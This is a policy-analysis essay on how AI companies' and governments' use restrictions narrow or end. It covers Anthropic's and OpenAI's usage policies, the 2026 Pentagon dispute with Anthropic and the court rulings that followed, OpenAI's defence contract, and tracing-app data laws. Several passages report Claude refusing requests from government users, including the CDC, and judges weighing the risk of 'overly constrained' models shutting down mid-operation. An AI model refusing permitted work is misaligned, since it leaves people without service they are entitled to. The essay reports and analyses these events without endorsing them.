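A company can also keep a ban in its public policy but exempt chosen customers. Anthropic's 2023 policy did not provide for this. Since 6 June 2024, the company has reserved the right to agree different limits with "certain governmental customers", suited to their missions and legal powers, if it judges the safeguards adequate. The current policy contains the same clause.

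Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes the first exceptions. Selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, for example to combat human trafficking, identify covert influence or sabotage campaigns, or warn of another country's military preparations. They still could not use it for disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations or the design or use of weapons. At first the exceptions covered only models at the second of the company's safety levels, which rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

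The 2023 policy prohibited "covertly tracking, targeting, or surveilling individuals", which is part of the work of intelligence agencies. The June 2024 clause therefore made a first exception possible less than nine months after the ban began. The ban still applies to ordinary customers, and anyone who reads only the list of prohibited uses will think it applies to everybody.

OpenAI's current arrangement is similar but wider. Its policy effective 20 November 2026 forbids national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses "without our review and approval". It also lets the company make case-by-case exceptions to other restrictions for "specific partners", after considering the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. The partner does not have to be a government. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) adds that express permissions in existing agreements continue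 to apply.

Some limits are supposed to bind approved customers too. OpenAI requires national security customers to preserve human judgment in high-stakes decisions, "including the use of force", and prohibits mass domestic surveillance and the evasion of legal oversight. OpenAI would not need the first requirement unless it thought an approved customer might use its models to help make decisions about force. In three years, the company has gone from banning "military and warfare" uses to setting conditions on how its models may contribute to warfare.

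The current policy is stricter in one respect than the January 2024 text, which left the armed forces unsure what they could do. A military customer must now ask first. But a ban that OpenAI can waive on request does not commit it to refusing anyone, so the ban's value depends on how often OpenAI says no. The policy does not require the company to publish its decisions.

Outsiders can learn less when a company loosens a promise through a contract than when it does so in the other ways. Anyone who kept a copy of the old page can prove that a company deleted a ban, and readers of a published exception can see who benefits and argue about whether they should. The terms of a contract usually become public only if one of the parties discloses them. Anthropic, for instance, has revealed that its contracts with the Pentagon never included mass domestic surveillance, but it did so in a statement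 about a dispute over those contracts.

An exception in a contract may also be harder to withdraw than the original ban was. The customer can sue if the company takes away a use the contract allows, but members of the public who relied on the ban usually have no grounds to sue if the company drops it.

Companies have a respectable argument for tailoring the rules in this way. A general policy has to work for millions of anonymous users, some of whom would misuse any permission, while a government agency has a known identity, legal duties and, in a democracy, some form of oversight. An analyst looking for traffickers and a stalker looking for a former partner may type almost the same request, and the company can sensibly allow one and refuse the other. But this argument does not justify keeping the terms secret, because a company can describe its exceptions in general terms without naming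 the agencies, as Anthropic did in its early announcement.

### Bans that changed without disappearing

Some bans have become narrower without formally ending, and most of their wording is unchanged. In June 2024 Anthropic prohibited using Claude to score people on their trustworthiness or social behaviour. The current policy prohibits this only "without notification or their consent", so a company that tells people about the scoring may be free to do it. Over the same period Anthropic added an exception for medical and safety reasons to its ban on systems that infer people's emotions.

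Anthropic's rules on police use changed more in structure than in length. In 2023 and 2024 the company banned all law enforcement uses except those it listed, such as back-office work and searches for missing persons. Today it lists the uses it prohibits and allows the rest. It now explicitly permits legal research by police, which was previously allowed only if it counted as back-office work.

When Anthropic rewrote these rules in 2025, it said it was only stating its existing position more clearly and had not changed what it allowed. That may accurately describe how its staff had applied the old rules. But the old rules prohibited any new police use until Anthropic permitted it, whereas the new rules allow any that Anthropic has not prohibited. The difference is considerable because new uses appear every month in this field.

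Other bans have become conditions. Anthropic's 2023 policy prohibited automated decisions about who gets a job, a home or a loan. From June 2024, Anthropic allowed customers to use Claude in such decisions if a qualified person reviewed the result and the customer disclosed the use of AI. The practical change may have been small, since a decision that a person properly reviews is not fully automated. But human review is a safety standard that a customer can meet by hiring reviewers. If those reviewers approve whatever Claude suggests, the decisions are in effect automated, which the 2023 policy prohibited.

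In its announcement of the November 2026 policy, Anthropic described most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. OpenAI has used the same word or a similar one for several of its revisions. If the old text ruled out a use and the new text allows it, the promise has ended or has a new exception, whatever the company calls the revision. By this test, the deletions of "military and warfare" and of personalised vote targeting both ended promises.

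### Rules that became stricter

Usage policies do not only get looser. In the revision that ended the ban on targeting voters, Anthropic made several other rules more explicit or more demanding:

| Subject | What Anthropic's policy of November 2026 forbids or requires |
|---|---|
| Surveillance | Customers may not track people without consent, whether live or by analysing data collected earlier, or build tools for such tracking |
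| Policing | Claude may not make or suggest decisions to investigate, charge or arrest someone |
| Weapons | The ban expressly covers targeting and fire-control software and the arming of drones |
| Deception | Customers may not set up networks of fake sites to influence the answers that search engines and AI systems give |
| Machines | If Claude controls equipment that could injure people, a qualified person must be able to stop it |

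Rijo reports that Anthropic also changed when it punishes customers. It used to act if it learned of a violation, and now it may act if it suspects one. It can also respond more mildly than before, for example with a warning.

Anthropic states that it already prohibited networks of fake accounts and news sites, under rules scattered across several sections. It says it combined those rules into one section after finding state media and commercial firms using Claude for such campaigns. Cornelißen points out that even a pure clarification has consequences, because customers and their lawyers can now cite the explicit text.

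The stricter rules mostly concern misuse by people Anthropic does not want as customers. Propagandists do not negotiate with the company, and banning them loses it little legitimate business. The rules it relaxed had blocked researchers, advocacy groups, campaigns and government agencies, all of whom might pay for the service and had respectable reasons to complain. The pattern has exceptions, since the rules on surveillance and weapons also exclude customers with money, but it suggests that a ban is more likely to last when the people it excludes have no legitimate way to ask for its removal.

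Counting the rules in a policy can be misleading, because a company can add rules while dropping promises that people relied on. Anthropic's list of uses forbidden to everyone had 12 sections in June 2024 and has 15 now, but over the same period the company ended its bans on political advocacy, lobbying and voter targeting.

### Enforcement and downloadable models

A usage policy is easiest to enforce when customers reach the model through the developer's own servers. Anthropic has a team that monitors for violations and can slow, limit or cut off a customer's access, though it does not catch everyone.

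Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers. The developer can attach a licence that forbids military use, but it cannot see what users ask the model to do or cut off their access. To enforce the licence, it would have to learn of a violation, identify the user and sue, and a lawsuit against a foreign army is unlikely to succeed. If the developer later adopts a stricter licence, copies already downloaded remain usable.

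An official exception to a downloadable model's licence matters mainly to organisations that would have obeyed the ban, such as a defence contractor with a legal department. Less scrupulous users could already ignore the ban. The date it ends therefore shows when the developer changed its mind, but very little about when the forbidden use began. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, however, ending a ban can change who uses it for the forbidden purpose.

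### The dates compared

The table sets out the promises whose dates are clearest. Two rows cover the political rules because Anthropic ended them at different times.

| Promise | Start | First exception | Formal end | Company's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: weapons and surveillance among "AI applications we will not pursue" | June 2018 | None established | 4 February 2025 | AI had evolved, and democracies should lead |
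| OpenAI: no "military and warfare" | 2023 or earlier | Possibly the DARPA project | 10 January 2024 | Clearer rules, and room for national security work |
| Anthropic: no "political advocacy or lobbying" | 15 September 2023 | None established | 15 September 2025 | The ban also blocked legitimate uses |
| Anthropic: no "targeted campaigns" in elections | 15 September 2023 | None established | 12 November 2026 | Refocusing of the elections rules |
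| Anthropic: no covert surveillance of individuals | 15 September 2023 | June 2024, by a clause for government contracts | None | Beneficial uses by selected agencies |

Of the promises that ended, Google's lasted the longest, followed by Anthropic's ban on targeted campaigns at just under three years and two months. Google had made its promise to its staff as much as to the public, after a staff revolt that lost it a defence contract, and openly breaking the promise would have risked another revolt. The political rules had no comparable group to defend them. This explanation is tentative because there are so few cases, and Google's list is also older than the others. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has had a usage policy for as long as Google's promise lasted.

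The surviving bans are less famous. For example, OpenAI kept its ban on developing weapons when it deleted "military and warfare", and has kept it in every revision since. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) and the current version both extend the ban to buying and using weapons, including conventional ones. In 2023, Anthropic banned designing weapons and using Claude for "battlefield management". Both bans, now more than three years old, are in its *Usage Policy* (2026).

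## What happened when a government demanded that an AI company drop its limits?

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense told Anthropic to give up its last two limits on what the armed forces could do with Claude. When Anthropic refused, the department labelled the company a security risk, and within hours OpenAI agreed to supply AI for classified work. Two federal courts have since reached opposite conclusions about the label.

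### The limits Anthropic gave up and the two it kept

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The Intercept sued for the contract documents and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage", for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting", as Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

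Defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had expanded beyond foreign intelligence analysis to some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a human decision. Both limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it.

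In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on the Pentagon platform GenAI.mil. The Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept an "all lawful purposes" clause, which lets a customer use a system for anything the law permits, even if the supplier's own policy forbids it. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

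Anthropic gave different reasons for its limits on weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons. A better model could meet that objection, so this limit is closer to a safety standard than to a non-use promise. On surveillance, Anthropic also argued that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Improving Claude would not fix that problem. jasmi.news' *AI vs. the pentagon* cites reporting that the real obstacle was a Pentagon plan to analyse commercial bulk data on Americans. Buying such data is often legal, so a promise to obey the law would not necessarily have prevented the plan.

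Anthropic did not treat both limits as absolute. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said the company's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Department would have to call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession. Michael described it as a demand for an "approval role" in operations, and a commander would understandably not want to telephone a software company during an attack. With a flat ban, the armed forces would at least have known in advance what they could not rely on Claude to do.

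### The ultimatum

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Department contract for AI services. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions.

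Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. In a statement quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the company pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

Trump posted on social media at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a revised contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

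The Pentagon's reasons came largely from a four-page memorandum by Michael. He cited Anthropic's refusal, its supposed ability to alter the model, its "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press, and an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. This use of Claude was not a known breach of Anthropic's limits, since Michael said the contract clearly permitted it and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to it.

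### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Congress lets only the D.C. Circuit hear cases under one of them. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation made under the other statute, and a panel upheld it 2–1 on 25 September. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes that ruling in detail.

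| | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, originally part of the 2011 defence authorisation act | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage" or otherwise subvert a system | "Manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
| Measures under review | The designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic | The exclusion of Claude from the Department's supply chain |
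| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated Anthropic's right to due process | Harmless, because Anthropic later had a chance to respond |

The rulings differ partly because they apply different statutes, and to that extent they are compatible. Lin held that Section 3252 covers covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under that law. But it read the 2018 law as covering any manipulation, even with good motives, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

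The two rulings are harder to reconcile on why the government acted. Lin relied on the words of officials, including Hegseth's accusation of "arrogance" and Michael's memorandum, which said the risk had grown as Anthropic took the dispute to the press. For two years before that, the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits while granting it a top-secret facility clearance. The government also told Lin that Anthropic might tamper with a future model whatever the contract said, so she concluded that signing would not have protected the company. The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused the contract term.

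One reason the courts differed is that they were judging different measures. A contract dispute can explain why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, but it can hardly explain why a firm that sells boots to the army should have to stop using Claude in its own accounts department, as Hegseth's post required. The government conceded in California that no statute authorised that ban. The courts may also have been considering different speech. The majority found that the Pentagon had not acted because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation, while Lin was mostly concerned with the company's criticism of the Pentagon during the negotiations. Officials could have tolerated years of advocacy and still punished the company for embarrassing them in February.

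The courts also viewed the technical risk differently. In California, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, because the company cannot reach a model once the Department has installed it. The D.C. Circuit looked at later versions, which Anthropic shapes through training, because the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models, so opacity cannot explain why it excluded only Anthropic.

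The majority had a more specific reason for concern, which was that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Lin discussed one such case, in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

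### Should elected officials decide?

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the president and the defence secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks". One risk is that a model makes a terrible mistake with a weapon, and another is "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026) and ruining an operation. Unlike Anthropic's leaders, a president who gets the balance wrong can be voted out.

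Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, makes a related argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He says that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses, arguing that commanders then cannot be sure what will work. Thayer filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists 15 briefs supporting Anthropic, from groups that include former military leaders, civil liberties organisations and Catholic theologians.

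Democratic control is a good reason to let the Pentagon choose its suppliers, but neither court had to decide whether it could. Amodei had offered to help the Department move to another supplier, and Lin's ruling left it free to do so. The harder question is whether the government may also bar its contractors from using Claude in government work. The majority said Hegseth could make a "clean break" rather than examine how each contractor used the model. Lin, applying the older statute, found no explanation of why ordinary procurement rules, which already restrict some subcontractors, would not have been enough.

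Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should cover only subversive and deceptive acts, because the 2018 law lists it alongside verbs such as "sabotage". In her view, Congress did not mean the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

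Her reading has a practical advantage over the majority's. Every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so if doing this openly counts as manipulation, the government could apply the label to any of them. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats. The majority could reply that Congress chose broader language in 2018 than it had in the earlier law, and presumably did so for a reason.

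On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force until the court acts.

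### OpenAI's contract, clause by clause

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February and added wording on 2 March. It says it has three "red lines", which rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as scoring citizens. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is more qualified than these red lines.

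| Clause | What the limit rests on | Who could change that |
|---|---|---|
| The Department may use the system "for all lawful purposes" | The law, operational requirements and established safety protocols | Congress, the president or the Department, depending on the rule |
| The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where existing rules require human control | Law, regulation or Department policy | The Department, for its own policy |
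| It will not take over other high-stakes decisions that require human approval | The same rules | The Department, for its own policy |
| Autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that use AI must pass rigorous tests | A Department directive dated 25 January 2023 | The Department |
| Intelligence work must respect limits on handling private information | The Fourth Amendment, two statutes, an executive order and Department directives | The president, for the order; the Department, for its directives; Congress, for the statutes |
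| No "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information | The same authorities | The same bodies |
| No domestic law enforcement, except as the law permits | The Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military as police, and other laws | Congress |
| Added on 2 March: no deliberate domestic surveillance of US persons, including with purchased data | Existing law, and an interpretation that the Department accepted in the contract | For that interpretation, OpenAI and the Department together |

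OpenAI's red line on weapons has no exceptions, but the contract forbids the model from directing a weapon only where another rule already requires human control. If the Department stopped requiring human control, this clause might no longer forbid anything. The contract's next sentence requires testing, which is only a safety standard.

The original surveillance clause was also weaker than the red line. The word "unconstrained" means the clause could allow monitoring of large numbers of people under some constraint, however loose. The 2 March addition is the strongest limit in the published text. It covers personal data that the government buys from companies, which was reportedly the sticking point in Anthropic's negotiations. It still applies only to deliberate surveillance, so it may not cover information about Americans that officials collect incidentally while watching foreigners.

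Other limits do not depend on surveillance or weapons law. OpenAI runs the models on cloud servers and does not install them on military devices. It keeps control of what it calls its safety stack, which includes classifiers, programs that check how people use a model. OpenAI staff with security clearances monitor the work. The Department confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Department violates the terms.

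OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself, so a cloud service cannot power them. This argument is persuasive for a drone that has to keep fighting after it loses its radio link, but less so for one that stays connected.

OpenAI says that if the government changed the law or its policies, the Department would still have to follow the current standards, because the contract refers to the rules "as they exist today". The published wording supports this only in part. The weapons directive has a date, which suggests that the parties meant that version. The two intelligence statutes have only their years of enactment, 1947 and 1978, which do not show whether later amendments count. The phrases "applicable law" and "Department policy" have no date, and a court could easily read them to mean whatever is in force at the time. Unless another part of the contract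 settles the matter, OpenAI's answer is one plausible interpretation, and the Pentagon might not share it.

### What critics said, and what the other companies accepted

Amodei attacked the deal in a memo to employees, written on 27 February and leaked in early March. He called the reported safety layer "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about these issues. He wrote the memo before OpenAI added its stronger language on surveillance, and he runs a direct competitor. The newsletter jasmi.news says that "all lawful uses" means "basically whatever" under US military law. That is an exaggeration, because military law does prohibit some things, but the clause adds no prohibition of its own.

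OpenAI replies that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It says that other companies removed technical safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. Lin's findings partly support this, since Anthropic could not enforce its two limits or see whether the Pentagon was observing them. OpenAI also says that the Department regards mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it. But the Department could change its plans without breaking a promise, and a later administration's lawyers may read the law differently.

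Anthropic's written limits were clearer, but OpenAI has a better chance of noticing a violation. The value of that advantage depends on whether OpenAI, having seen how the government treated Anthropic, would cut off the armed forces' access if it found a violation.

The papers Biddle obtained include a contract for OpenAI's deployment on classified networks. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies AI and military conflict at Cambridge, told him that the documents show engineers "working in lockstep" with the Department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. Such work can comply with all of OpenAI's red lines, which do not rule out surveillance abroad or help in choosing targets that a person then approves. A reader who knew only the red lines might well expect the company to be less involved in killing.

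Google and xAI accepted contracts in July 2025 under the same programme, with the same maximum value. In September 2026 The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release the documents on their classified work, so outsiders could not compare those terms with OpenAI's. Hegseth's January order covers all AI contracts. He told Anthropic that other suppliers had not objected, but a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

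### Who paid for the refusal

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and its income from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company because they were worried about the designation. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

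Anthropic made these forecasts while trying to persuade a judge, and Lin's order of 26 March blocked most of the measures within a month. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen since then. Lin replied that growth under the protection of her order is weak evidence of what would happen without it. In April the D.C. Circuit described the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", in an order summarised in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The true cost is probably well below Anthropic's forecasts, but it could grow because the 2018 designation remains in force.

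The dispute has also harmed companies that never promised anything. Contractors that had built Claude into their products told Lin, through their trade associations, that partnerships had been frozen and that they had to re-engineer what they sell to the government. After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*). CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary by a technology trade group, criticizes the ruling for leaving contractors unsure what else might count as a supply chain risk.

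The dispute hurt the government too, because the Pentagon had to remove a model it had praised. In April the White House still discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. Anthropic was able to refuse partly because it had something the government still wanted. A smaller developer that depended on defence contracts might not have survived long enough to win in court.

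The people whom the surveillance limit protects gave up nothing for it, and they may have gained less than Anthropic's sacrifice suggests. The company could keep its promise about Claude, but it could not stop the Pentagon from buying another model the same day. If Americans now have any contractual protection against the military using AI to search purchased data about them, it comes from the clause OpenAI added on 2 March. OpenAI says it added the wording to make its principles clear, but the timing, three days after the public row, suggests that Anthropic's refusal helped bring it about. If so, Anthropic made most of the sacrifice for a limit that now appears in its competitor's contract.

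## Does writing a promise into law make it last?

Anthropic lost customers by keeping its limits on Claude, while OpenAI lost little by deleting its ban on military use. A law can change these incentives by adding consequences for breaking a promise. Germany's ban on using road-toll data for other purposes has lasted more than 20 years, and Australia's law on its COVID-19 tracing app held until officials deleted the data. But a legal ban did not stop German police from obtaining data from another tracing app, and a legislature can repeal an ordinary statute whenever it has the votes.

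### Why a sincere promise can fail

Economists call a promise a credible commitment if whoever made it will still have reason to keep it when the time comes. A promise is weak if the promiser will later gain by breaking it and faces little penalty for doing so. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that this problem affects even a government that wants only what is best for society.

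One of their examples is a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built houses there, but once the houses exist, it is best to protect them. The government may say it will never build levees. People who expect it to change its mind build houses anyway, and the government then builds the levees.

In the simplest version of their model there are two periods. The government sets policies π₁ and π₂, people make choices *x*₁ and *x*₂, and *S* measures how well things turn out for society. People's first choice depends partly on the policy they expect later. A government that could bind itself in advance would therefore take account of how π₂ affects *S* through that first choice:

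(∂*x*₁/∂π₂) × [∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁)]

By the second period, people have already made their first choice, *x*₁, so a government that picks the best policy from then on leaves this term out. Leaving it out is harmless only if the term is zero, either because people's first choice did not depend on the later policy or because that choice made no difference to *S*.

For a tracing app, *x*₁ is people's decision to enrol and π₂ is the government's later decision about police access. Before the launch, the government has good reason to rule out police access, because fear of it would keep people away. Once most people have enrolled, the records exist and a detective with an unsolved murder has a strong case for looking at them. The original promise may have been sincere, and Kydland and Prescott add that officials can go wrong even when they weigh all the future effects of a decision.

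Suppose an official gains *g* by breaking a promise and loses *c* if someone finds out, which happens with probability *d*. The official has reason to keep the promise if *dc* is greater than *g*. A criminal penalty raises *c*, and an inspector raises *d*. Damage to reputation also counts toward *c*, as do the penalties in laws on AI developers' public statements.

Legislators can also make the promise harder to withdraw. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) distinguishes formal entrenchment, which works through the rules for repealing laws or amending constitutions, from functional entrenchment, which works through a policy's political effects. For example, a party might pass a policy that strengthens its allies, who then help defend it.

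Functional entrenchment can protect a non-use promise, as the US Census Bureau's own need for confidentiality did. It can also protect the uses that people feared, as agencies' dependence on the Social Security number did. Levinson and Sachs also ask when such obstacles to change become undemocratic. That is a fair question about non-use promises, because later voters may want the police to have records that earlier voters kept from them.

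### Singapore: ministers' assurances

Singapore launched its COVID-19 tracing app, TraceTogether, in March 2020. It used Bluetooth to record which other users had been close by, and kept the encrypted records on the phone for 25 days. If a user tested positive, the records went to the health ministry. On 5 June the minister responsible, Vivian Balakrishnan, told Parliament that "this data is only used for contact tracing" (official text of his reply, *TraceTogether Programme*, 2020). He said the same three days later when he presented a wearable version for people without a suitable phone (South China Morning Post, *Singapore to give out coronavirus tracing devices called TraceTogether Tokens*).

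However, Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code lets the police order anyone to hand over data for a criminal investigation. On 4 January 2021 a member of parliament asked whether this power covered TraceTogether data. Desmond Tan, a junior home affairs minister, replied that it did (Tan (2021), in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). He also listed safeguards, including up to two years in prison for officials who misused the data. But that penalty applied to unauthorised use, so it did not cover police use authorised by the Code.

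The next day, in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (2021), Balakrishnan admitted that he "had not thought of" the Code when he gave his assurance. Parliament also heard that the police had already used the data once, in a murder case (The Star's *Singapore used contact tracing data in case involving murder*, 2021). The government has not said when the police obtained the records. The case dated from May 2020 and the app deleted records after 25 days, so investigators who wanted data from the time of the killing probably obtained it by late June, about when ministers were giving their assurances.

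The promise lasted seven months in public, but the law had allowed the police to use the data all along. A general statute already gave them that power, and nobody had exempted this data from it, so they did not need a new power or a vote in Parliament.

The opposition found the timing of Tan's answer suspicious. The government had linked the easing of restrictions to 70 percent of residents joining TraceTogether. In *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill on Investigatory Exceptions to TraceTogether*, Singh (2021) pointed out that enrolment had reportedly reached that level on 21 December, two weeks before Tan's answer. In *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, Lim (2021), another opposition member, said that several ministers had given "blanket assurances" since at least mid-2020, and asked why the truth had taken months to come out. The timing fits Kydland and Prescott's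 model, in which the temptation to break a promise grows once people have acted on it, but it is not evidence of a plan. Tan was answering a question from a member of parliament, and a government that meant to deceive people could have stayed silent.

Participation rose after the government admitted breaking its promise. It was 78 percent on the day of Balakrishnan's admission and about 92 percent of everyone over the age of six by 30 April. By then only 1,155 people out of 4.9 million had asked to leave (Balakrishnan's *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration*, 2021). These figures probably understate the loss of trust, because people wanted the restrictions lifted, and anyone with doubts could stop carrying the token without telling the government. They are still some evidence against the theory that people participate less after a government breaks its promise.

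### What Singapore then wrote into law

On 8 January the digital ministry acknowledged the government's error in not mentioning the Code and promised legislation (MDDI's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions*, 2021). Parliament passed the law in February under an urgent procedure. It limited police use to seven categories of serious offence, including terrorism, killings, kidnapping, rape and drug crimes that carry the death penalty. Officials who used the data for anything else faced a fine of up to 20,000 Singapore dollars, up to two years in prison, or both (MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act*, 2021). The limits applied whatever any other statute said, so the Code could no longer override them as it had overridden the original promise.

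This law made an exception to what ministers had promised in June 2020, but it also narrowed what the police could legally do, because before February 2021 the Code had covered every kind of crime. Balakrishnan defended the exception by saying that it would be "untenable" to refuse on principle to check the data after a serious offence, the news site Mothership (2021) reported. He is surely right about any single murder case, but he could have made the same argument in June 2020 to tell people what they were agreeing to.

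The narrower promise appears to have held. The law required the government to delete the data when it no longer needed the system, and by 1 February 2024 it had done so, except for the records in the May 2020 murder case (MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry*, 2024). The police will keep those indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction or sentence. The government kept records from only one case, which suggests that the police made little use of their access, although they may have looked at other records and discarded them.

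### Australia: a statute with prison sentences

Australia's app, COVIDSafe, also used Bluetooth to record contacts between phones. It appeared on 27 April 2020, two days after the health minister issued an order to protect its data. On 16 May, the Parliament of Australia's *Privacy Amendment (Public Health Contact Information) Act 2020* replaced the order. One of the Act's stated aims was to "encourage public acceptance and uptake" of the app. Parliament was restricting the government so that people would enrol, which is how a government should behave according to Kydland and Prescott's argument.

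Anyone who collected, used or disclosed the app's data for a purpose the Act did not permit could go to prison for five years. The permitted purposes were contact tracing and a few supporting tasks, such as keeping the system secure. The police could use the data only to investigate breaches of the same rules. It was also a crime to decrypt the records on someone's phone or to make anyone use the app. An employer who demanded that staff use the app, or a shop that turned away customers without it, faced the same penalty. India's promise that Aadhaar would be voluntary had no comparable protection when ministries began to require it.

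The Act also cancelled the effect of any other Australian law that would have permitted a forbidden use. Singapore's ministers had forgotten about one general police power, but the Australian clause covered even powers that nobody had remembered. Only a later Act of Parliament could override the clause, and only by expressly permitting the use despite the ban.

The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), could inspect any agency that handled the data and had to report every six months. Its final report, *Report under Part VIIIA of the Privacy Act 1988* (2022), identified 20 medium privacy risks at state and territory health authorities, some of which had copied app data into their own paper or electronic records. The report found that the authorities were generally taking reasonable steps to protect the data. A separate inspector reviewed six intelligence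 agencies and found no evidence that any of them had deliberately accessed the data between May and November 2022. This finding is better evidence than a lack of news stories because the inspector's job was to check for such access.

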